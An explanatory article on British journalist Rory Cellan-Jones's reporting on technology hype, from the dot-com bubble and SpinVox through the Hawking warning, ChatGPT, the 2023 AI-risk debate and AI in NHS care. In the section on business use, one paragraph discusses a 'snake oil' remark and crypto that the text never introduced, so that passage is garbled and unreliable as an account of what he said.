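# Rory Cellan-Jones on ChatGPT and generative AI since leaving the BBC

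## His technology reporting before ChatGPT

Rory Cellan-Jones (born 1958) is a British journalist and author who spent forty years at the BBC and was its technology correspondent from January 2007 to the end of October 2021. He now writes Always On, a technology newsletter with a focus on health, named after his 2021 book. He left the BBC thirteen months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced a mass public to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound after learning patterns from large collections of examples. His BBC reporting on AI therefore concerns earlier systems.

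He came to technology from business news, with no technical training. He studied modern languages at Cambridge, and he admitted in Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2021), a long oral-history interview, that his only science O-level, physics, was his worst result. He joined the BBC in Leeds in 1981 and moved to the London television newsroom in 1983. A year or so later he and his colleagues went on strike over the arrival of computers there, and settled for £300 each. After a spell as a reporter in Wales he began to specialise in business. In 1995 the BBC sent him to New York for a couple of weeks. Netscape, which made an early web browser, had just floated on the stock market, and its shares were soaring. On that trip he interviewed Bill Gates about a book predicting what the internet would change. He came away far more interested in technology companies than in business stories such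 as Marks and Spencer's annual results.

### The dot-com boom as a hype cycle

His first book, *Dot.Bomb* (2001), is a history of the British internet bubble, a very clear example of a hype cycle. In a hype cycle, a new technology attracts inflated claims, then disappointment, and sometimes later finds a settled use. The research firm Gartner draws this as a curve of expectations over time, which climbs steeply to a peak, falls into a trough, and then rises more slowly to a plateau.

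Britain's dotcom boom was short. In 1998 the electrical retailer Dixons started Freeserve, an internet provider that charged no subscription and took a share of its customers' phone charges. Fourmilab (2004), in a note on Cellan-Jones's book, dates the real mania from Freeserve's flotation in mid-1999 and the collapse from spring 2000, days after the travel site lastminute.com sold its shares to the public. In the months between, two venture funds came close to investing $15 million in First Tuesday, a networking party for entrepreneurs, at a valuation of $62 million. According to the publisher's description of the updated edition, *Dot.Bomb* (Cellan-Jones, 2003), the fashion site boo.com spent £100 million trying to sell designer sportswear.

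The foreign-policy writer Mark Leonard (2006), in *Review*, found several explanations in the book for what went wrong. Public relations firms had dot-com clients to promote and newspapers wanted stories of instant riches, so coverage drove up prices. Small shareholders swapped tips on bulletin boards where nobody could tell fact from rumour. Analysts whose job was to give investors impartial advice were also publicising the flotations. Many buyers knew the prices were mad but expected somebody else to pay even more a week later, which works only while new buyers keep arriving. Sarah Knowles, reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, put more weight on the companies' unrealistic profit forecasts, dismal management and rush to float.

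Leonard thought the book worked better as a romp than as analysis, because it followed the spectacular failures and neglected quieter, more sensible companies. That omission matters for the last part of the cycle, when the technology settles into use. Knowles reported that Cellan-Jones found little to be cheerful about after the crash, although he expected online sales to keep changing budget airlines and financial services. In 2021 Cellan-Jones told Archives of IT that the crash had wiped out most of the frothier firms, but that more sophisticated companies from places like Cambridge had survived and the boom had raised the profile of the chip designer ARM.

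He also concluded that someone can be right about a bubble without knowing when it will burst. He remembered a stock-market pessimist (Tony Dye, he thought) who kept warning of a crash and lost his job about a month before it came. Cellan-Jones himself called Tesla's share price senseless for two or three years while it kept rising. He later compared the dot-com years with the AI start-ups of the 2020s.

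### The iPhone, Google Glass and SpinVox

His record on hype contains errors in both directions, and one case where the hype was initially partly his own.

In January 2007, at the start of his time as technology correspondent, Cellan-Jones covered Steve Jobs's unveiling of the iPhone in San Francisco. A producer in London rang to demand that he get hold of the phone for the Ten O'Clock News, so he borrowed one from Apple's marketing chief, Phil Schiller, and held it up to the camera. Some viewers complained that the BBC had given a product launch undue prominence, and a newspaper columnist mocked him for holding it like a holy relic. He defended the report on *Newswatch*, the BBC's viewer complaints programme, by asking whether the Model T Ford would have made the television news. In the BBC's *The iPhone launch* (2017), he wrote that he had soon regretted the comparison, but that ten years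 and two billion smartphone users later it no longer looked so outlandish. This is a fair verdict on the product, but the complaint was about news judgement on the day, when nobody could have known how important the phone would become, and he himself had blogged at the time that he disliked the hyperbole.

Cellan-Jones misjudged Google Glass, a headset that overlaid information on the wearer's view. Very excited by a demonstration, he persuaded the BBC to get him one and wore it for three months while friends and family told him he looked like an idiot. He came to agree with them, and concluded that clever technology fails if people dislike how it looks and feels. He also misjudged Facebook. When he met Mark Zuckerberg in 2008, he suggested that Zuckerberg should have accepted a billion-dollar offer for the company.

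The SpinVox case bears most directly on AI. SpinVox, a British company, turned voicemails into text messages, supposedly with speech-recognition software. Cellan-Jones had featured it a couple of times, having "swallowed the PR", as he later put it. Then an insider contacted him, and in July 2009 he reported that people in call centres did most of the transcribing. SpinVox's in-house blogger, James Whatley, replied that humans stepped in only when the software needed help and heard only fragments of a message.

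In *Spinvox, we stand by our story*, Cellan-Jones (2009) went through the company's denials one at a time. Egypt's communications minister had told a trade magazine the year before that Egyptian staff listened to the messages and typed them out, in a 50-seat pilot that was to grow to 2,000 seats. An American customer had received a message containing an unfamiliar phone number. A friend of the customer rang it and reached a man who said he worked in a Pakistani call centre under contract to SpinVox, where staff had gone two months without pay. Whatley would not disclose what share of messages humans handled, and compared the figure to Coca-Cola's recipe. Cellan-Jones therefore based his claim about "the majority" of messages on workers' accounts and other testimony, not a count. But the refusal did not help SpinVox's case, and he learned from the story that a product sold as AI might depend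 on cheap, hidden labour.

### Stephen Hawking and the AI stories

In his best-known AI story, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December, Cellan-Jones (2014) reported Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The physicist, who had motor neurone disease, was answering a question about a new Intel communication system he was trying out, which used word prediction by the British company SwiftKey. He argued that a machine that matched human intelligence would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not keep up. People now call this kind of danger existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future.

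The software that prompted the question was distantly related to ChatGPT but much simpler. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right* explained that it modelled the words Hawking had used before in order to guess his next one, much like predictive text on a phone. Hawking could then choose from a few suggested words. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that developers train to predict text. During training it processes an enormous quantity of writing, and a program adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or part of a word that came next. To write, it calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process, which can continue for pages. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

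Cellan-Jones put Hawking's warning in his headline and first sentence, and noted early on that others were "less gloomy". The main dissenter in the BBC article was Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that humans would stay in charge for a decently long time and that AI would probably do good. He also thought that full AI would come within a few decades, and that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them. He therefore considered disaster less likely than Hawking did, but still possible. The article also quoted the entrepreneur Elon Musk on Hawking's side and mentioned the more immediate worry about jobs. It quoted no academic AI researcher, which is a gap in a story about whether a physicist was right about a field outside his own. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reported the warning the next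 day, with a comparison to the *Terminator* films.

The BBC's *Stephen Hawking*, a first-person follow-up from October 2016 that is probably also by Cellan-Jones, covered the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. Hawking said there that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The reporter also spoke to Maggie Boden, who had worked on AI for more than fifty years. She was not worried about imminent extinction, but the use of robots to care for old people scared her because she feared it might be dehumanising. The article ended by calling such questions more urgent than a future Terminator.

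On 10 October 2017 Cellan-Jones gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI, alongside Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* and Andrew Orlowski of *The Register*. He described the hype cycle, which he mistakenly credited to Deloitte, and said that AI was "possibly at the peak hype stage". He said the press releases in his inbox had been about big data five years earlier, then about the cloud, and were now all about AI. According to the transcript in UK Parliament's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, he also said "I feel partly responsible for the hype", explaining that Hawking had told him AI was likely to kill everyone in 40 or 50 years. His published report had used "could" rather than "likely" and had given no date. He wanted the peers to think about more immediate risks, such as bias in algorithms and the infrastructure that driverless cars would need.

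He set out the sceptical case at more length a few days later, in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence*. A government-commissioned review by the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had just cited an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035 and lift annual growth from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent. An economist he knew called that growth rate "staggering" because it would exceed that of the boom decades of the 1950s and 1960s. Cellan-Jones accepted that the software was advancing quickly and wrote that the scientists would no doubt be right one day, but he thought "we can afford to relax for a while yet". Factory owners had needed decades to reorganise production around electricity, and he expected infrastructure, regulation and social attitudes to hold AI back in the same way.

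He was right to discount the promise of driverless cars, which did not fill British roads in the next few years. He was wrong about the peak, because the excitement of 2017 was small compared with what followed ChatGPT five years later. It is also easier to see now that his argument about slow infrastructure applies to robots and self-driving cars, but much less to a chatbot that anyone with a web browser can use.

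### *Always On* and life after the BBC

*Always On: Hope and Fear in the Social Smartphone Era* (2021) is mostly about phones and social networks. In *Book Review* (2021), Terence Eden, who had worked in the smartphone industry when the iPhone came out, praised the chapter on SpinVox and Cellan-Jones's honesty about predictions that turned out wrong. On AI, the book returns to the Hawking interview. Cellan-Jones told Archives of IT in December 2021 that he had "kind of" agreed with the many people who knew more about AI than Hawking and had found the warning slightly hysterical.

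By then he was having second thoughts. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, was giving that year's Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series, on living with AI, and Cellan-Jones had been in the audience for the first. Russell supported his argument for worrying early with a story from physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of releasing the energy of the atom, and the next day a Hungarian émigré (Leo Szilard, whose name Cellan-Jones could not recall) read about the speech and worked out in principle how to do it. The story suggests that an expert's confidence that something is decades away may be worth little, though it does not show that dangerous AI is close. Cellan-Jones did not say that it was, but he took the warning more seriously from Russell, whose field it was, than he had from Hawking.

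His view had shifted in a similar way on the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. It had felt over-hyped to him at the time, but he later had more sympathy for those who argued that nothing went wrong because so many people had worked to prevent failures.

Another prediction from those weeks can now be checked. Zuckerberg had just renamed Facebook's parent company Meta and promised a "metaverse", a shared virtual world. *Veteran tech reporter warns against tech titans' overreach* (2021), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, asked whether people would really be living in it five years later. Cellan-Jones did not answer yes or no. In RNZ's *Looking back on tech titans' takeover of media* (2021), he said the idea deserved to be taken seriously because people were already spending more of their lives online. But he noted that an earlier virtual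 world, Second Life, had not lasted, and that headsets had remained a niche product. Without a breakthrough that made them less clunky, he asked, "how many people want to do that?" Not many did, and in April 2026 RTÉ's *Reality check* called the project an $88 billion flop. His experience with Google Glass may have helped him judge the metaverse's prospects.

Since leaving the BBC, Cellan-Jones has focused increasingly on health technology, which he had sometimes covered there, including in a report on the digital health company Babylon Health. He has Parkinson's disease and planned the newsletter partly as a place to write about it. By October 2023, when Boardwave, a network for European software executives, profiled him, he also had a column in *Which?* magazine and some consultancy work. He and several other people with Parkinson's present *Movers and Shakers*, a podcast sponsored by Boardwave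 about living with the disease.

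## ChatGPT and the AI-risk warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Users could ask for an essay or computer code and get a fluent answer in seconds, but the answer could be false. ChatGPT generates probable text, and an invented court case can be as probable as a real one, so it often stated inventions as confidently as facts.

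In early 2023 Cellan-Jones was a guest on *Reasons to be Cheerful*, a podcast by the former Labour leader Ed Miliband and the broadcaster Geoff Lloyd. According to the notes for the Reasons Revisited episode *Is this the future of humanity?*, he was there to explain what ChatGPT was and, as a joke, whether its training data had been "pro-Ed". Kate Devlin of King's College London then discussed education and trust, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, discussed the ethical questions. The notes link to Cellan-Jones's report on Stephen Hawking but do not include any quotes from his answers.

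They also link to a report that OpenAI had underpaid workers in Kenya. *Time* had revealed in January 2023 that these workers, employed by a contractor, earned less than $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The case partly resembles that of SpinVox, the voicemail company whose use of call-centre staff Cellan-Jones had exposed in 2009. Both products depended on cheap labour that customers did not see. But ChatGPT writes its own replies, whereas SpinVox's staff were doing the job that the company credited to its software.

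It is not clear whether Cellan-Jones tested ChatGPT himself in those months, or what he made of its answers. If he did, any account of it is most likely to be on his Twitter feed or in his newsletter. Reletter's directory entry, *Rory’s Always On Newsletter*, lists 341 issues, about two a week. *Bye Bye Babylon* (Cellan-Jones, 2023), his August newsletter article on the collapse of Babylon Health, does not mention ChatGPT, although he complained in it that there was "often little substance behind the hype about AI in health".

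### Hype or reality?

On 3 April 2023 he hosted an episode of *Crossing Channels*, a podcast made by the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse and the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, where his wife, the economist Diane Coyle, was one of the directors. *Are emerging technologies more hype than reality?* (Bennett Institute, 2023) covered generative AI and the metaverse. Interest in the metaverse was already fading by then, while OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, less than three weeks earlier.

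Cellan-Jones hosted the episode and asked the questions. The institutes' published summary lists three topics: why these technologies attracted so much interest, whether people should be excited or worried, and what policymakers could do about the risks. It does not include his own answer to the question in the title.

His guests included Sam Gilbert, César Hidalgo and Jeni Tennison. Gilbert, an entrepreneur and researcher at the Bennett Institute, had written a policy brief on crypto and the metaverse. Hidalgo, who led a research centre at the University of Toulouse, had run experiments on how people judge machines. He found that people tend to judge a human by intentions and a machine by the result, so they forgive a machine less readily for an accident. Tennison had founded Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data about them.

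The Bennett Institute reported that all three guests concluded that new technologies need "deliberative and participatory governance structures". In a deliberative process, such as a citizens' assembly, members of the public hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. A participatory process gives people affected by a technology a part in decisions about it. Someone could support both whether or not they thought generative AI was overhyped. It is unclear from the summary whether Cellan-Jones shared the guests' view.

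### The pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement

Hawking had been an outsider to AI, but in the spring of 2023 similar warnings came from some of the field's most distinguished people.

The first was an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. It argued that developers were racing to build systems they could not understand or reliably control, and that safety researchers needed time to catch up. Elon Musk signed it, as did Stuart Russell, whose Reith Lectures had made Cellan-Jones take the danger more seriously in 2021. No leading laboratory paused. Some critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, objected that the letter fed the hype by treating chatbots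 as the beginnings of superhuman minds, and that it drew attention away from harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers. Cellan-Jones had made a milder version of the second point to the House of Lords in 2017.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google got even more attention. Hinton, a British computer scientist, had helped to develop the neural networks on which modern AI depends. He resigned on 31 March, according to Lambert's *A warning from the godfathers of AI* (2023), and the news broke on 1 May. He left so he could speak freely about the risks. Amanpour and Company, in *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), introduced him as someone who thought the threat might be more urgent than climate change.

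Hinton had long assumed that computers would need to become more like brains to match them, but now he doubted it. He told the BBC that thousands of copies of a digital model could each learn something different and share it instantly, as if everybody in a crowd knew whatever any one of them had learned. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing. He concluded that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and might then take control. Lambert reported that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award with Hinton, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, disagreed about this. Bengio had the same fears as Hinton, while LeCun expected AI to bring positive change. LeCun thought that language models were still far from human intelligence, and that engineers would be able to make more capable systems safe as they built them. Expertise alone therefore did not settle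 the matter, which is a problem for anyone who, like Cellan-Jones, had discounted Hawking for lacking it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named no policy, so it was much easier for the chief executives to sign than the pause letter, which had asked their companies to stop something they were doing.

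The extinction debate was still unsettled in late 2026. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio went further than the 2023 statement by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at almost every mental task, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

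### Bletchley Park and Cellan-Jones's remarks that autumn

The British government initially proposed no new AI law. Under its white paper of 29 March 2023, published a week after the pause letter, existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own sectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in July that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator that could do this properly.

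By the autumn the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was giving much more weight to extreme risks. On 1 and 2 November he held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Several governments and leading companies also agreed that states should help to test such models before release. Sunak set up an AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) to carry out this testing for Britain. The institute could examine a model only if the developer cooperated, and it could not block a release.

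Cellan-Jones's Babylon article does not comment on the pause letter, Hinton's resignation or the extinction statement, and neither does his profile in Boardwave, which appeared in October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The published descriptions of his podcasts do not mention these events or the summit. He may have discussed them in the recordings, in his newsletter or on Twitter, and their absence from these sources is not evidence that he agreed with the warnings or dismissed them.

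He did talk about Musk, who had signed the pause letter and would attend the summit, but these remarks did not concern Musk's views on AI risk. He told Boardwave that he would be "very wary" of interviewing Musk again because Musk was manipulative, and that he would bring evidence of what Musk had done to destroy Twitter. He recalled their 2016 interview, in which Musk predicted that owning a car you had to drive yourself would become like owning a horse, something people did for sentimental reasons. Cellan-Jones called such claims "outrageous", but he also counted Musk among his favourite interviewees.

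The profile also returned to the Hawking interview, of which Cellan-Jones was very proud. He said the story had gone around the world. He spoke of it as a scoop and did not say whether nine years of progress had made the warning seem more credible.

In the profile, he said he hoped that by 2033 AI would have sped up drug discovery, dealt with many of the NHS's productivity problems and given patients a more fluid and useful relationship with their doctors. But he admitted that this would be hard, and that the NHS could end up "awash with data" that it did not know what to do with. He doubted the NHS's ability to use what the software produced more than the software itself. Two months later he raised a similar doubt about businesses.

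### "Question marks" over business use

In December 2023 Cellan-Jones was the guest on the season's last episode of the UKTN podcast, which covers British technology companies. The notes to the episode, *Career reflections from dot-com chaos to ‘bonkers’ Elon Musk*, quote him as seeing "question marks" over how well businesses will integrate large language models.

These are different criticisms, and nothing in the notes puts LLMs in the same class as crypto. The snake oil insult was aimed at people who sell something worthless. There was plenty to support it, since a New York jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, of fraud a month before. Cellan-Jones's doubt about integration concerns how much companies will use LLMs, and he could hold it while thinking that they work. The quoted phrases are too short to show how strong his doubt was, or whether he had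 particular businesses in mind.

He also gave his thoughts on the metaverse and compared the dot-com bubble with the "plummeting valuations" of start-ups in 2023. UKTN reported that he saw similarities and differences, without saying what they were. Valuations had fallen largely because central banks had raised interest rates, which made investors less willing to wait years for a profit. The Swedish payments company Klarna, for example, fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion a year later. Leading AI companies were an exception, and OpenAI's valuation was rising fast. His comparison was with start-ups in general, so it does not imply that he thought AI was another dot-com bubble.

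The "Jane and Rory" who present *Breaking the AI hype cycle* (2023), another podcast from that autumn, are Jane McCallion and Rory Bathgate, not Rory Cellan-Jones. They give their full names in *How suitable is ChatGPT for businesses?*, an episode of the same IT Pro series.

Businesses had good reasons for caution in 2023. In June a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Samsung banned staff from using such chatbots after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. To use an LLM for serious work, a company has to decide which data to give the model, who checks the output and who is responsible for a mistake, and it saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the job.

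Another problem is reorganisation, which Cellan-Jones had raised in 2017 with the example of electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old layout of shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. Similarly, a firm that gives staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may benefit only slightly.

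Two studies from the same year suggest that the benefit depended heavily on the task. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average, and the newest agents gained most. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better answers on tasks that suited the model. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than colleagues working without it. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they were facing, so the problem was as much how to fit the model into their work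 as what it could do.

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in November 2023 and 800 million at the same event in October 2025. This growth shows that chatbots were not a passing craze, though Cellan-Jones had not said they were. The figures don't measure how many businesses have integrated chatbots, because they include people who use ChatGPT for homework or holiday plans and employees who consult it only now and then.

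Surveys of companies are more relevant. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two-thirds said they had not begun to scale it across the whole enterprise. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. These figures are based on managers' own answers, cover all kinds of AI, and predate large improvements in the models. Still, they suggest that two years after the podcast most companies had found some use for the technology, but far fewer had reorganised around it.

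The survey gives some support to Cellan-Jones's doubt about integration. But he gave no date or measure for his "question marks", so no later figure could prove him simply right or wrong.

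## AI in health care and UK policy on adopting it, 2023 to 2026

Since leaving the BBC, Cellan-Jones appears to have said more about AI in health care than in any other field. He complains that companies exaggerate what their software can do, but also that the NHS is too slow to adopt software that works.

### *Bye Bye Babylon*

Cellan-Jones wrote about exaggeration in *Bye Bye Babylon*, a newsletter article of 9 August 2023. Babylon Health was a London company that offered video appointments with GPs and a chatbot that asked about symptoms and suggested possible causes. Matt Hancock had called its product "revolutionary" when he was health secretary, and its founder, Ali Parsa, had said its mission was to bring affordable health care to everyone on earth. Cellan-Jones told readers to treat such praise from a minister and such ambitions from a founder as warnings. He told them to stay well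 away if the BBC's *Six O'Clock News* had also featured the company as an example of where AI was heading. He had made that report himself and wrote that he "should have known better".

The BBC's *Babylon puts a doctor in the machine* is probably his written version of the report. It appeared on 25 April 2017, the day the Royal Society published a study of machine learning, and invited readers to imagine an app that could give them an accurate diagnosis at any hour. Babylon was announcing a £50 million investment. Parsa said its AI would soon diagnose better than doctors, although he wanted it to help them, not replace them. The article attributed the biggest claims to the company but quoted nobody who had tested them. Its main reservation, at the end, was that patients might take a long time to trust a machine with sensitive information. Many patients did sign up, mostly to see human doctors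 by video. The problems were the chatbot's accuracy and the cost of the doctors, neither of which the article examined. Six months later Cellan-Jones told the House of Lords that AI was possibly at peak hype.

Soon after the broadcast, he began to have doubts about Babylon, including about the chatbot that could supposedly beat GPs in an exam. In the summer of 2018, Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81 per cent on questions from the final assessment for trainee GPs, against an average pass mark of 72 per cent, as Digital Health News reported in *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018). The company had used what it called a representative sample of questions, and it compared its score with a pass mark, the minimum a new GP must achieve, rather than with the scores of practising GPs.

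Babylon published a paper with the announcement. Enrico Coiera, a specialist in medical informatics, reviewed it in *Paper Review* (2018) and found only one clear head-to-head comparison with doctors. The comparison used 30 written cases, and the doctors did better when only the first-choice diagnosis counted. Coiera called the exercise "very preliminary and artificial". Babylon had already trained the system on those cases, and software can do very well on cases it has seen but badly on new ones.

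Cellan-Jones singled out one critic, David Watkins, a consultant oncologist. According to Telecare Aware's *Echoes of Theranos in Babylon Health?*, Watkins had been sending the medical devices regulator evidence of mistakes by Babylon's chatbot under the name Dr Murphy before he identified himself on the BBC's *Newsnight* in February 2020. In his best-known example, he entered the symptoms of a heart attack for a man and for a woman. The chatbot raised the possibility of a heart attack for the man but suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman. Babylon replied that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its own clinicians had found only 20 genuine errors. That is under 1 per cent, but emergencies are a small share of what people ask a symptom checker about, so a program could miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate.

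A clinical trial might have answered the question. In *Medical Advice From a Bot*, Babylon's Keith Grimes told Undark that the company had taken important steps to test the technology's safety, but not yet "in the form of clinical trials".

### Why GP at Hand lost money

Babylon's other product, GP at Hand, was an NHS practice whose patients usually saw a doctor by smartphone first. Cellan-Jones thought it innovative, but he saw a political problem and a financial one.

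GP at Hand's political problem was that it attracted young professionals and left older, costlier patients with traditional surgeries. The NHS pays practices mainly a yearly sum per registered patient, adjusted for age and need, regardless of how often the patient sees a doctor. Surgeries therefore rely partly on the money for patients who rarely come in to fund the care of those who come often. Martin Roland (2019), in *General practice by smartphone*, warned that GP at Hand could destabilise care for the patients with the greatest needs. The trade publication Pulse+IT gave the opposing argument, that the young professionals were cheap to look after anyway and would no longer fill waiting rooms with minor complaints.

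The same payment system explains the financial problem. An app that makes it easy to see a doctor encourages people to see one more often, but Babylon received no more money when they did. A software company can add a million users at little extra cost, but Babylon had to hire more doctors as it grew. In *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, Alison Powell (2026) uses Babylon as an example of "blitzscaling", or growing a technology company very quickly, and of the damage it can do in public services.

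Cellan-Jones became much more suspicious of Babylon after an insider rang him early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the furlough scheme, the government was paying most of the wages of staff whose employers had no work for them. The insider asked why a pioneer of remote medicine needed the scheme when patients could hardly visit a surgery. He believed Babylon was using furlough as a cheap way to shrink a business that was not financially viable. He also said managers censored criticism on the company's internal messaging system. He was a single anonymous source, but by spring 2022 Parsa had confirmed that Babylon was struggling to make money from the NHS and was turning to the United States.

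Babylon had raised money in 2019 at a valuation of more than $2 billion. In 2021 it joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company set up to buy a private business, and within months its shares had lost 90 per cent of their value. Cellan-Jones wrote that it had gone into administration that week, but the British subsidiary formally did so later in August, according to a TechCrunch report that Bruce Lawson, a former employee, quoted in *Farewell Babylon Health*. The administrators sold much of it to eMed.

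He concluded that there is "often little substance behind the hype about AI in health", and that medicine needs a more sober approach than the rest of the technology industry. He did not conclude that the NHS should keep private companies out. GP at Hand still had 100,000 patients, and he praised it for giving them a flexible and approachable service that many of them loved.

Babylon's collapse is weak evidence for this, because a company can fail even if its AI works, and GP at Hand lost money on human doctors. The poor testing of the chatbot, which doctors had been pointing out for years, is much better evidence. Rachel Clarke complained in *Why Matt Hancock’s promotion of Babylon worries doctors* (2018) of zealots undeterred by a lack of evidence. *A Cautionary Tale* (*British Journal of General Practice*, June 2019) compared Babylon with Theranos, the American blood-testing company whose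 technology never worked. It is unclear how much of his own doubt Cellan-Jones made public before Babylon failed.

### Slow adoption and patient data

Four months later, Cellan-Jones complained about caution in another episode of *Crossing Channels* that he hosted, *Can technology rescue ailing health services?* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2023). The institutes in Cambridge and Toulouse released it on 4 December 2023. He gave more of his own opinions than a host usually does. He said that when he had looked at how different industries used smartphones, health care was "way behind just about every other industry". Shan Morgan, who chaired a large hospital trust in Devon, mentioned that NHS trusts had until March 2026 to introduce electronic patient records. Cellan-Jones found this extraordinary, since most patients would think such records had become common in the late twentieth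 century.

He also described meeting the head of a health technology firm who had moved his whole operation to the United States because parts of the NHS were keen to experiment with the product but not to pay for it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity, replied that a service with a fixed budget has to set priorities and cannot buy whatever inventors bring it. But she also gave an example that supported his point. A London teaching hospital had developed software to spot pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, and its head of AI told her that it would certainly reduce deaths. The finance officer refused to pay the £60,000 a year it cost. If that account is right, the software was good but had no sponsor, the opposite of the NHS's problem with Babylon.

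Cellan-Jones spoke about data as a patient with Parkinson's and an ocular melanoma, a cancer of the eye. He writes about research into both conditions, yet very few of the innovations he covers have reached his own care. He blamed this partly on "excessive caution" among doctors about sharing data for research. He was extremely keen for researchers to have his data, and ended the programme with a plea for patients to have access to their own records.

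People with serious illnesses have more to gain from research than most, so his willingness may not be typical. In 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their data after the government announced a plan to collect GP records centrally, and ministers had to postpone the plan. Dixon concluded that AI could stall unless the public was "absolutely part of this picture". Cellan-Jones asked Morgan about the controversy over Palantir, the American company involved in NHS data, but did not give his own view.

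### The breast-screening trial

On 4 February 2025 the government announced a trial that seemed to answer both of his complaints, because it would bring AI into the NHS and test it properly. Two specialists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, in the NHS screening programme, so that one can catch what the other misses. In the trial, called EDITH, AI would take the place of one of them. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would start in April and involve nearly 700,000 women, 30 sites and five AI systems. The government put £11 million into it.

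Cellan-Jones responded that week with a newsletter post, "The AI Breast Cancer Plan - putting the brakes on innovation?". In its opening lines, listed in Reletter's directory, he wrote that the announcement "seemed like really good news" and a sign that the NHS was at last moving into the fast lane. The word "seemed" and the title suggest he had an objection, most likely that a big national trial could delay tools that hospitals were ready to use. Companies were already selling such tools, and a hospital that wanted one might now have to wait years for the trial's results. But the title is a question, so he may have thought the delay worthwhile.

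There were good reasons for a trial. In *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), the UK National Screening Committee reported that humans were still better than AI at spotting possible breast cancers. It based this on a review of 36 AI systems in three large studies. A single radiologist was more accurate than 34 of the systems, and two radiologists working together were more accurate than all of them.

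AI improved after that, but most researchers were testing it on old scans, where they already knew which women had cancer. Tests on old scans cannot show how radiologists behave once they have the AI's opinion. Some may trust it too much, and others may spend so long checking false alarms that it saves no time. In the studies Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reviewed, AI had performed at least comparably to human readers, but for these reasons they concluded that prospective trials, which follow women from the screening appointment onwards, were essential. According to Newnham College's *Newnham report sets out roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in radiology*, they recommended testing several companies' products at several centres, much as EDITH was to do.

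Finding more cancers is also not always good for patients, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause illness. A woman with one of these may go through unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. A more sensitive reader may find more of these cancers along with the dangerous ones. Phil Whitaker (2025), in *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good*, thought that medicine was too complex for politicians in search of a good headline. The charity Breast Cancer Now welcomed the research but said that screening also needed enough trained staff and up-to-date IT.

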